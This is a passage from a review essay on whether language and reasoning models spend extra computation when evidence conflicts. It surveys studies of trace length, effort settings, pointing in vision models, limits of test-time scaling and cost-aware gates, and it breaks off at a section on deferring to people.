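| Ouro's gate | Expected benefit of another loop | Continue if loops usually break such ties | Stop, if it has learned that loops won't help |

The convergence test and the confidence readouts treat the two situations alike. A gate could treat them differently, but it would do so based on the expected benefit of more computation. It might well use a conflict signal to predict that benefit, just as it might use sentence length, rare words or the number of operations in a sum.

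To find out, researchers could compare inputs that differ in conflict but not in length or in how rare their words are. For example, they could ask a looped model when the Arden bridge opened, after showing it one of these pairs of notes:

| Version | Notes | Signals that should call for extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The Arden bridge opened in 1931. The Arden bridge closed in 1947. | None (the baseline) |
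| Conflicting | The Arden bridge opened in 1931. The Arden bridge opened in 1947. | Conflict, uncertainty and perhaps difficulty |
| No answer | The Arden bridge flooded in 1931. The Arden bridge closed in 1947. | Uncertainty |
| Two steps | The Arden bridge closed in 1947. It had opened 16 years earlier. | Difficulty |

Each version has twelve words. The notes would use many different names, years and verbs, and their order would vary, so no single word would reveal the condition. The researchers would count the loops at the token from which the model predicts the year. If the gate responds to conflict, it should use more loops for the conflicting notes than for any other version. If it measures change, the number of loops should depend on how much the prediction changes between loops, whichever version the model is reading.

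The researchers would also have to check that the representations of both years are active when the model processes the conflicting version, because if the model ignores the second note, its representations don't conflict. They could then weaken one year's representation without changing the text and see whether the model stops sooner.

Ouro's gate allows an even more direct test. If a probe for conflict has the direction v, adding v to the state changes the gate's score, before σ is applied, by w·v. If w·v is close to zero, the signal has almost no direct effect on the gate, even if the probe is accurate. The signal could still affect the gate through what later loops compute from it.

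## Do reasoning models think longer when they are in conflict?

A standard reasoning model on its own can spend more computation on a question only by writing a longer reasoning trace. Researchers can count the tokens in a trace and compare the count with how long people take to answer the same question. Most of these comparisons use questions that differ in difficulty, and conflict is only one source of difficulty.

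### Problems that take people longer

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on seven kinds of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, two kinds of logic problem, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers counted the model's tokens instead of seconds because its processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much work the model does (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

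Within each kind of problem, problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. The average correlation was 0.57, according to de Varda's online summary (2025), which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Across kinds of problem, the correlation between average times and average token counts was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

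Across all the individual problems together, the correlation was 0.92, but much of this probably comes from the differences between tasks. If people need seconds for a sum and minutes for a grid, a model that writes a little about every sum and a lot about every grid will match them closely, even if it writes no more about hard sums than easy ones. The 0.57 figure better measures whether a model responds to the difficulty of a particular problem.

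Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, calls this kind of sensitivity "difficulty registration." It doesn't require conflict, since a person or a model may spend longer adding three numbers than two because there are more steps, without considering more than one answer.

### The dispute over the match

Three letters in *PNAS*, which published the study, disputed what the match means. In the first, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if the traces do the same job as human thinking, changing their length should change the answers. They lengthened, shortened and removed the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with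 two-digit numbers, which take people longer.

Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write more about harder problems because its training data paired them with longer worked solutions, and that it may not use the extra text to solve them. The model would still have to recognise, at least roughly, which problems are hard, although it might do so from the topic or length of the question. A model that can do sums within its layers may also write more about harder ones, even if it doesn't need the text. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on whether the traces are useful than on whether their length follows difficulty.

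The second letter, by Yueqing Hu, suggested that traces may be "performative scaffolding", in which each piece of text influences the text that follows but the trace need not represent the computation that produces the answer. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that much of the text can be removed. De Varda doesn't regard the traces as a transcript of the model's thinking either. He told MIT News that they often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the actual computation probably doesn't happen in language.

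In the third letter, Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. The letter's example is a bird and a car, which both take longer to travel further but move differently.

De Varda and colleagues replied to all three. Hu, who wrote the second letter, and Tianhong Wang summarise the replies in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). In their summary, the replies defend the match as a robust finding about how much effort different problems call for, not about the algorithm that people or models use. On this narrower claim, a trace's length can be informative even if the trace is unfaithful, just as a person's response time is informative even if they can't explain how they reached their answer. However, the narrower claim makes the match less relevant to conflict monitoring, which is a claim about mechanism.

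Hu and Wang also report evidence that models do not merely imitate long solutions. In an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, models trained to copy reasoning models' traces matched people's response times less well than the originals did (average correlation 0.34 versus 0.64). The copies still wrote long traces but distributed the length differently. Training by reward on checkable answers may therefore have taught the originals something about difficulty that imitation did not pass on.

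### Changing the effort setting

If trace length reflects a running assessment of the problem, changing how much effort a model is allowed might change how well it matches people. Hu and Wang tested this by running gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on the same kinds of problem, except the ARC puzzles.

Across tasks, the correlation between average trace length and people's average response time barely changed with the effort setting. It was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting caps the total.

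The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. Hu and Wang point out that a constant match is uninformative if the effort setting doesn't change the traces, and on arithmetic the average length was about the same at high effort as at low effort. Lengths changed somewhat more on the tasks with longer traces, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. The statistics are also inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the results were about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference to the match as if it did. By convention, even moderate evidence requires a ratio of three.

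An effort setting could work well and still leave the correlation unchanged. If high effort doubled the length of every trace, the hardest problems would still have the longest traces, and the correlation, which Hu and Wang calculated from logarithms, would be the same.

A policy learned in training can still respond to what happens during a problem. The exit gate in the looped model Ouro has fixed weights, but its score depends on the state of each token. Similarly, a reasoning model could learn in training to write more whenever two answers compete, including in conflicts it has never seen before.

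Hu and Wang's most informative result may be their comparison of easier and harder sums. They tested four sources of difficulty, in digits and in words, on both models, which made 16 comparisons at each effort level. The models wrote more tokens for the harder sums in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort. These are closer to 16 tests than to 48, because the effort setting hardly changed the traces. Three-number sums and two-digit sums are also longer to read, so a model could be responding to the length of the question. Length doesn't explain the effect of carrying, because 24 + 13 and 24 + 18 look equally long but only the second requires carrying a 1. When the numbers were in digits, people were reliably slower on sums with carrying, and gpt-oss-120b wrote reliably more tokens for them. Neither effect was reliable for sums in words.

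Other models respond much more strongly to their effort settings. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that in one condition GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium, which is more than a threefold increase from low to medium. Hu and Wang's findings on two gpt-oss models may therefore not apply to models whose effort settings work differently.

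In April 2025, at least, telling a model how long to think was less reliable than using a setting its developers had trained it to follow. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-R1 to keep its reasoning to a given number of tokens, but it did not adjust the length to match.

The main developers now offer settings that control how much a model reasons. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, lists an effort parameter for OpenAI's models and a token budget for Google's Gemini 2.5. Anthropic is replacing the token budget with an effort level in its newest models. At a fixed setting, a model still writes more about some questions than others, and a conflict signal could be one reason.

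### Longer traces on failed attempts

Han-yu Wang uses the term "deliberation allocation" for how further work is distributed once difficulty has arisen. For example, two people may agree that a puzzle is hard, but one gives up while the other carries on. To study this, he compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using data released by de Varda and colleagues and the human data behind it. The main comparison covers 400 ARC-type visual puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and others by six open-weight reasoning models from 2025.

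The models registered difficulty to some extent. Problems that took people longer got longer traces, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30 in the five models with enough data. Failed traces were also much longer than successful ones. On its own, this second result could be due to difficulty, because hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures. Han-yu Wang therefore gave each puzzle its own baseline:

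log t = α + β c + β_LRM (c × LRM) + δ_agent + γ_item + ε

Here t is the duration of an attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. The variable c is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and LRM is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. γ_item is the puzzle's baseline, δ_agent adjusts for systems that are generally slower or wordier, α is a constant, and ε is the residual. β measures how much longer people's successes last than their failures on the same puzzle, and β_LRM measures how much this difference changes for models.

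The estimated interaction, β_LRM, was −0.66 log units (95 percent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). The ratio of successful to failed durations is therefore about half as large for models as for people (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). The table gives this interaction for three tasks and the results of separate analyses of people and models.

| Task | People's successes, compared with failures | Models' successes, compared with failures | Interaction (log units) |
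|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

People who solve a visual puzzle typically spend about 27% longer on it than people who fail, while models that solve it typically write about 21% fewer tokens than models that fail. The intuitive reasoning task shows the same pattern, although the difference for people is small enough to be chance.

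For relational reasoning, the result depends on the analysis. When Han-yu Wang analysed the models separately, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, as people's were. In the joint analysis, the models' successful attempts were shorter. That analysis uses one baseline per problem for both people and models, and it depends mostly on people, who contributed 20,052 attempts. If a problem is unusually hard for models, their failed traces will be long relative to that baseline. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so the large interaction is weak evidence. The shared baselines may exaggerate the interaction for visual puzzles too, but there people and models show opposite patterns even when analysed separately.

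The comparison is also limited in all three tasks because each model attempted each problem once, so a failed trace and a successful trace for the same puzzle came from different models. The human data don't identify who made each attempt. Careful people may take longer and succeed more often, in which case we could infer little from the pattern about how any one person decides when to stop. The models also failed most of the visual puzzles (DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of 298), and stronger models might show a different pattern.

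AI agents that search for information show a similar but weaker pattern. In *How AI agents search*, correct answers mostly came with shorter traces and fewer repeated queries, but the differences were generally small and did not appear in every agent.

### Why persistence is not control

A model may produce a long failed trace without being in conflict. On visual puzzles, failed traces contained about 0.43 more expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per thousand characters than successful traces of the same length. A model might produce these expressions when two rules for a grid compete, but it might also produce them when it has found no rule. On relational reasoning, failed traces contained more repeated phrases instead. Han-yu Wang did not measure whether competing answers were active on either task.

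A model can also write more when it gets an answer wrong without monitoring for conflict. In the drift-diffusion model, decisions are slowest when there is no useful evidence, even though the decision threshold never changes. A reasoning model that writes until some answer looks good enough could produce long, wrong outputs in the same way. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, also produced longer outputs when it was wrong about relations, so this pattern can occur without training a model to reason.

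A model would have control if what it detects about its progress changed what it does next, for example by making it stop. Han-yu Wang relates this to the value of computation, the idea that another step is worthwhile only if its expected benefit justifies the extra computation. A model with good control would therefore write more about a hard problem it is likely to solve than about an equally hard one on which it is making no progress.

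People's behaviour on the visual puzzles looks somewhat more like this. They made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of their failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter. Some people gave up early, while others worked for a long time and still failed. When Han-yu Wang took the number of changes into account, the difference in duration between successful and failed attempts fell by about half, so part of the extra time on successful attempts went into trying things out.

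But a model can be right to keep reasoning even if it ultimately fails. It may continue because another step often does help, or because its training rewarded features of long answers whether or not the answers were correct. The length of the trace does not distinguish these explanations. Han-yu Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, which would show whether the extra tokens make success more likely.

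### Questions with competing answers

Garden-path sentences come closer to a test of conflict. They initially lead the reader to the wrong structure. In "While Anna dressed the baby slept in the cot", most readers first think Anna dressed the baby. The word "slept" then requires a different structure, in which Anna dressed herself. If someone asks whether Anna dressed the baby, the first reading suggests yes, although the sentence doesn't say so. "The baby slept in the cot while Anna dressed" uses the same words in an order that avoids the misreading.

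Marjanović and colleagues found in April 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces about garden-path sentences than about control sentences. We would expect this if the model spends more computation on conflict, and the small difference in wording between the two kinds of sentence rules out some other explanations. But the model also wrote surprisingly long traces about the simple control sentences. Garden-path sentences also appear in many linguistics texts, so a model may recognise one as a puzzle and write a long analysis without the two readings competing in its activations.

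Judgements about values can also help answer this question, because their difficulty can't be reduced to the number of steps in a calculation. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content moderation dilemmas*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 US adults pairs of social media posts, asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a policy similar to that of X (formerly Twitter), and recorded how long each choice took. Davidson gave the same pairs to six reasoning models and concludes that people and models respond similarly to the difficulty of these choices.

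However, a pair of posts can be difficult for two reasons. If one post contains a threat and the other a slur, the two answers conflict because there is strong evidence against both posts. If both posts are harmless, there is little evidence for either answer. A person or a model might take longer in both cases, so sorting the pairs by how clearly each post breaks the policy would help separate conflict from weak evidence.

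*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compares how models make the same decision with and without a nudge. A nudge presents options in a way that favours one without removing the others, for example by preselecting it as the default. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much with a default as without one. The model may have used the extra reasoning to evaluate the default, which would fit a conflict between the default and the option it would otherwise have chosen. But a default also gives the model more to read and consider, even when it matches the model's own choice. If conflict is the cause, a default the model would reject should lengthen its reasoning more than one it would have picked anyway.

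### A proposal about how conflict starts deliberation

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest how a conflict could lead to longer thinking without a separate monitor. Theirs is a theory of people, whom they model as if each had a language model in the brain. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The theory describes three steps:

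1. The question activates two patterns, the quick answer "10 cents" and the equation "bat = ball + $1".
2. Both ways of continuing have a substantial probability, so the distribution over the next step has high entropy. The person experiences this as conflict or uncertainty.
3. The person has learned a habit of working through such situations step by step, which continues until one answer clearly dominates.

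This account is appealing for language models because it requires only next-token prediction. Training could make a model more likely to begin a chain of reasoning when the immediate answers "10 cents" and "5 cents" are close in probability than when one is much more probable.

The proposal relies on entropy, so it does not separate conflict from ignorance, and Leibo and colleagues write of "conflict or uncertainty". A reasoning model that always writes a trace is not a good test of the second and third steps, because it starts reasoning whatever the entropy. Models that can skip the trace would be a better test. Researchers could measure the probabilities of the immediate answers, then check whether the model is more likely to reason when two of those probabilities are close.

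In this theory, deliberation may also settle the conflict in favour of the wrong answer. Leibo and colleagues describe a person who supports gun control and sees data about crime in different cities. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. Crime fell in more cities with a ban, but in a larger share of the cities without one (80 percent against 67). The person notices the conflict, calculates the proportions, and then looks for reasons to dismiss them. This is the rationalisation that Pennycook and colleagues described, and it can't be distinguished from an honest attempt to find the answer by its length alone.

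A direct test could use the notes about the Arden bridge, in which two sentences give different opening dates, and count tokens in the trace instead of loops. A model might point out the contradiction in its trace and then do no further work on the question, so researchers could add a version in which the notes agree on the date but contradict each other about the bridge's colour. A model that only comments on contradictions would write slightly more in both versions. A model that thinks longer because two answers compete would write much more when the dates differ, but hardly any more when only the colours do.

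## Does extra computation resolve the conflict?

Extra computation resolves a conflict only if it reveals evidence that favours one of the answers. When a model mixes up the features of several objects in an image, the image still contains the correct combinations, and attending to each object separately may be enough to find them. But rereading two documents that disagree may not show which is right.

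### Looking at one object at a time

People avoid mixing up the features of objects by attending to the objects one after another. Some vision-language models can do something similar, called pointing, in which the model writes the coordinates of each relevant object before answering a question about a picture. For example, to count four people in a photograph, it might write four pairs of coordinates and then the number 4.

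Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, investigated why this helps. They first found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches without pointing, its attention goes mainly to distractors that share a colour or shape with the target, as the theory of interference from shared representations predicts.

They then studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point to objects by writing their coordinates. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention settled on the object at that position, and the match was closest in layer 19. The training covered only the written coordinates, so the model could instead have attended to the whole picture at once while producing them.

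To find out whether attention determined the coordinates, the researchers replaced the model's attention for one object, A, with its attention for another, B. This made the model more likely to write B's coordinates. The effect was again strongest in layer 19, where a small set of attention heads produced it. If B came later in the model's usual order, the model skipped the objects in between and continued with the one after B. If the model had already counted B, it went on to the objects it had not yet counted instead of restarting from B, so it seems to keep a record of its progress. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Stopping them from attending to the image substantially reduced its accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

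Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a direct copy that simply answered and a pointing copy that pointed to each object and described it before answering. In a search task with 50 objects, both copies learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the pointing copy still did well when the picture contained more targets. Extra targets should make the search easier, so the direct copy had probably learned a pattern in the training pictures rather than how to search. In a counting task, the researchers trained both copies on pictures with up to ten objects and tested them on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing copy generalised well, while the direct copy's accuracy fell to zero for larger counts. Pointing also helped with photographs, although both copies struggled with these even when there were few objects.

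Pointing takes more tokens than a direct answer, so the extra computation alone might explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers trained other copies of the model to write a row of dots before answering, to describe the objects without coordinates, or to give the coordinates after each description. The copy that wrote the coordinates before each description did best. The benefit therefore depends on what the extra tokens make the model attend to, not only on how many there are.

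The model does not need to detect a conflict to do this, because it points to every object in every picture, even when no two objects share a feature. The training also relied on artificial pictures with known coordinates, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for a broad range of tasks.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "computation" to mean the number of parameters, so its title does not directly answer this section's question. The researchers gave 47 models a benchmark of 4,410 tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels, such as a car with the text "This is a truck". Average accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 85.2 percent when the features agreed and 56.7 percent when they conflicted. This gap was large in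 small models and mostly disappeared in large ones. The researchers compare it to the gap in people, which shrinks when they have more time to prepare an answer.

However, a larger model does more arithmetic on every input, with or without a conflict. It has usually also learned more in training, so it may read the picture or follow the instruction better. The result is therefore not evidence that a given model would do better if it used more computation on a conflict.

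In harder tasks that combined two conflicts, small models performed at chance whether or not the features conflicted, while larger models scored above chance when the features agreed and below chance when they conflicted. Wang and colleagues take this dip below chance as a sign of real conflict, because people show a similar dip when they have very little time. It does suggest that the larger models processed the misleading feature well enough to be misled by it. But even the largest models did not fully overcome the conflict in these tasks.

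In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), extra reasoning helped models far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The study tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

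Some of these errors may come from interference, since both example questions require the model to match a feature to the right object. A longer trace can help with interference only if the model goes back to the image while writing it. Pointing makes the model go back, but discussing its first impression does not. If the model's vision component never picked up the steam, neither would help.

### Facts that thinking cannot supply

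In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, factual questions to answer without outside sources. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer. They made the models think longer by raising the effort setting or the token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" when a model tried to stop.

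Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens but got almost exactly the same share of questions right. Several models gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Two models made fewer errors when they reasoned longer, but mainly because they declined to answer more often. In 93 percent of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier error on SimpleQA, it did so by declining to answer.

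The traces suggest how a model can grow confident in a guess by reasoning about it. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005", then described evidence it could not check, and finally said it was "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it resembles the rationalisation that psychologists describe in people. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through a trace at low effort and 17 percent at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer.

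Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T the text the model generates while thinking, and R its final answer. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much X reveals about A. If the model has no outside source, its answer depends only on the question and the text, and the text depends only on the question and the model. Each step can lose information about A but cannot add any:

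I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

If someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training data, the model has no information about which of 365 dates is correct, so its error rate is at least 88 percent however long it thinks. (The formula gives only a lower limit, and a guess would be wrong 99.7 percent of the time.) The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may know more facts or decline more reliably, but the limit applies to any model without an outside source.

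The same reasoning applies to disputed facts. If a model has no information that favors either of the two opening dates for the Arden bridge, any way of choosing between them will be right only half the time. Extra computation helps if the model has such information, such as the builder's death in 1940, but has not yet connected it to the question. Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model lacks the information it needs, and compute-limited if the model has the information but has not made full use of it.

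They illustrate the difference with GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. When the model had a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent and cut wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 percent. Without the tool, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

A model can also end a conflict by following a rule about which source takes priority. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a passage stating that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that Oslo is much too far south, but it answered "Oslo" because the question was based on the passage. Across 100 questions, its responses averaged 199 tokens with a correct passage and 219 with a false one. With an irrelevant passage, they averaged 1,311 tokens, and the model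 nearly always answered that it did not know. It used far more computation when evidence was missing than when evidence was contradictory, although more thinking could not supply the missing information.

### Evidence that contradicts earlier reasoning

A model may also have to choose between new evidence and its own earlier conclusion. To test this, Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, changed a fact in a passage, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had a model write a reasoning trace based on the changed passage. They then swapped in the original passage and asked for a final answer. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with the original passage and swapping in the changed one. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the current passage, whether or not that passage was true.

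When the model continued directly from its old trace to an answer, it usually repeated the outdated conclusion. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage only 24 percent of the time. When the researchers put the same trace and passage into a new request and switched off further reasoning, the rate rose to 78 percent. Across three models and two sets of questions, the new request raised the rate by 30 to 61 percentage points. In two of the models, much of the improvement came from placing the passage after the trace instead of before it. Resolving this kind of conflict therefore does not necessarily require more computation, because changing the order of the text can make a large difference by itself.

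The researchers tried two other remedies with Qwen3-14B. One added an instruction to check the trace against the passage. The other had the model reason again from the current passage, with the old trace included as notes that might be outdated or wrong.

| Method | Followed the current passage | Followed the old trace | Tokens, including the old trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the old trace | 14.1% | 72.2% | 77 |
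| Continue, with an instruction to check | 12.9% | 73.6% | 77 |
| Reason again | 86.6% | 4.4% | 145 |

The instruction to check had no benefit, but the model had to answer straight after the old trace, so it had no room to write out a check and produced hardly any more text. Reasoning again nearly doubled the number of tokens and brought the model close to the 90.2 percent it achieved when it reasoned from the same passages without the old trace. Some of this improvement may be due to the warning that the old trace could be wrong, since the model then knew which source to doubt.

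However, more room to reason is not always enough. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When asked directly, the large models recognised almost perfectly when a passage was irrelevant to a mathematics problem, such as a passage about photosynthesis. But accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers put such a passage at the start of a model's own reasoning trace and let it continue. In the worst case, which involved different kinds of unhelpful text, the model lost 92 percent of its normal accuracy.

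The researchers read 30 failed traces from the largest model. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In nearly all the failed traces, it stopped to reconsider a step within the wrong problem but did not notice that the problem itself was wrong. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the inserted text contained a wrong solution or solved a slightly different problem in full, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A model that can recognise a problem when asked can therefore still fail to act on it while reasoning. Starting again, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, may work better than adding more text to a trace that has already gone wrong.

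### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Marjanović and colleagues (April 2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve each of 30 competition mathematics problems 50 times and grouped the reasoning traces by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers with 7 to 11 digits. The model was always right with up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than 12, whatever the trace length.

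The comparison is between attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the fall. But the researchers did not control how long each trace was. A model that starts badly may write more because it is stuck, in which case the failure causes the length. Continuing did do harm in some traces, where the model found the right answer, wrongly rejected it and ended with another. In a separate test on easier problems, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short and could remove nearly half of its output without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that most of the extra text there was useless but harmless.

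In another experiment, the researchers created a conflict directly. They showed 32 short texts labelled as positive or negative to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to label another, without explaining the task. Some of the labels were the opposite of what the text suggested.

| Reversed labels | Accuracy by the true label | Average length of the trace (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
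| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

The reasoning trace was longest when most labels contradicted the texts' meaning but some still matched it. When every label was reversed, the model could find a consistent rule, and the trace was half as long. This fits the idea that conflict leads to longer reasoning, although mixed labels also make any rule harder to find. The extra reasoning did not resolve the conflict. In one trace, the model tried several explanations and finally guessed that a text was positive if it contained an even number of the letter "e".

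In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. They found this decline on some tasks they had designed to provoke it, but not on standard arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high. Their results therefore don't show that longer reasoning usually makes answers worse.

Marjanović and colleagues later found that Qwen3 and gpt-oss also do best at a certain trace length, even though gpt-oss reasons in a very different style. Training can change how reasoning length affects performance. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that models that answer questions about sound did worse or no better with longer reasoning until training rewarded the quality of the reasoning itself. The best version then improved with length up to a peak of 77.1 percent,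 at only 35 to 40 tokens. In the November 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning still brought larger gains on text and symbols than on pictures, so longer reasoning remains useful for current models on some kinds of problems.

### A gate that weighs benefit against cost

If extra reasoning helps on some problems and does harm on others, a system needs a way to tell them apart. He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, built one that draws on conflict monitoring and the expected value of control. It works in four steps:

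1. A fast model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gives a short answer without writing out any reasoning.
2. A separate network, the gate, reads the question, the answer and several measurements. These include the probability of the answer's tokens, the margin between the two highest logits, and whether the answer has a valid format.
3. The gate predicts how much a slow reasoning model would improve the answer, ΔQ, and how much that would cost, C. It combines them into a score, S = ΔQ − λC, where λ sets the weight of the cost.
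4. If S reaches a threshold, the system discards the fast answer and calls the slow model. Otherwise it keeps the fast answer.

For example, suppose the gate predicts an improvement of 0.30 and a weighted cost of 0.05. The score is 0.25, so the system calls the slow model if the threshold is 0.20. If the predicted improvement is 0.10 and the cost is the same, the score is 0.05 and the system keeps the fast answer, however uncertain that answer is. To train the gate, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and recorded whether each was right.

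He and Feng then tested the system on 5,000 new mathematics problems. The gate sent 410 of them (8.2 percent) to the slow model, and accuracy rose from 47.90 to 48.92 percent. For comparison, they sent the slow model 410 problems chosen at random or by simple measures of confidence. The table's counts of fixed and spoiled answers are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Problems sent to the slow model | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
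|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 46.76% | 55 | 112 |
| Smallest logit margin | 47.84% | 47 | 50 |
| Lowest token probability | 48.22% | 87 | 71 |
| Chosen by the gate | 48.92% | 111 | 60 |

The gain of about one percentage point is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the gate fixed almost twice as many answers as it spoiled. The gate beat the best confidence measure by only 35 problems, and that measure did very slightly better on the easier half of the test. The result for random problems shows why it matters which problems go to the slow model. That model was about 14 percentage points less accurate than the fast one on a typical problem, so calling it more often would have done more harm than good. With a better slow model, random calls might have helped, and the gate would have had less damage to avoid.

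A gate of this kind could achieve a larger gain. Going by the random sample, the slow model could have corrected about 670 of the fast model's errors across the whole test, and the gate found 111 of them. If all 410 calls to the slow model had gone to errors it could correct, accuracy would have risen by 8.2 percentage points.

The improvement also took far more computation, with the average number of tokens per problem rising from about 5 to 519. The system scored slightly lower than the fast model alone on He and Feng's own measure of accuracy minus cost (0.473 against 0.479), so it would make sense only for someone who gives correct answers more weight than that measure does.

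The experiment also does not show that a language model can monitor its own conflicts, because the gate is a separate network that He and Feng trained to predict improvement, not conflict. The logit margin is the closest measurement to a conflict signal, but a small margin can also reflect ignorance. Sending the problems with the smallest margins to the slow model fixed fewer errors than sending random problems.

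## Deferring to someone else instead of thinking longer

He and Feng's gate passed hard problems to another model. A system can also ask a person, who may have information that more thinking can't supply. For example, if a patient's hospital form has both "no allergies" and "penicillin" on it, a nurse can ask the patient which is correct.

A system can defer by asking for clarification and then carrying on with the task, or by handing the decision over to another person or system. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act. With the hospital form, the model could ask the nurse what the patient meant, pass the form to a doctor, or leave the allergy field blank. Abstaining often leads to a handover, because someone else has to deal with the blank field.

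### Chow's rule

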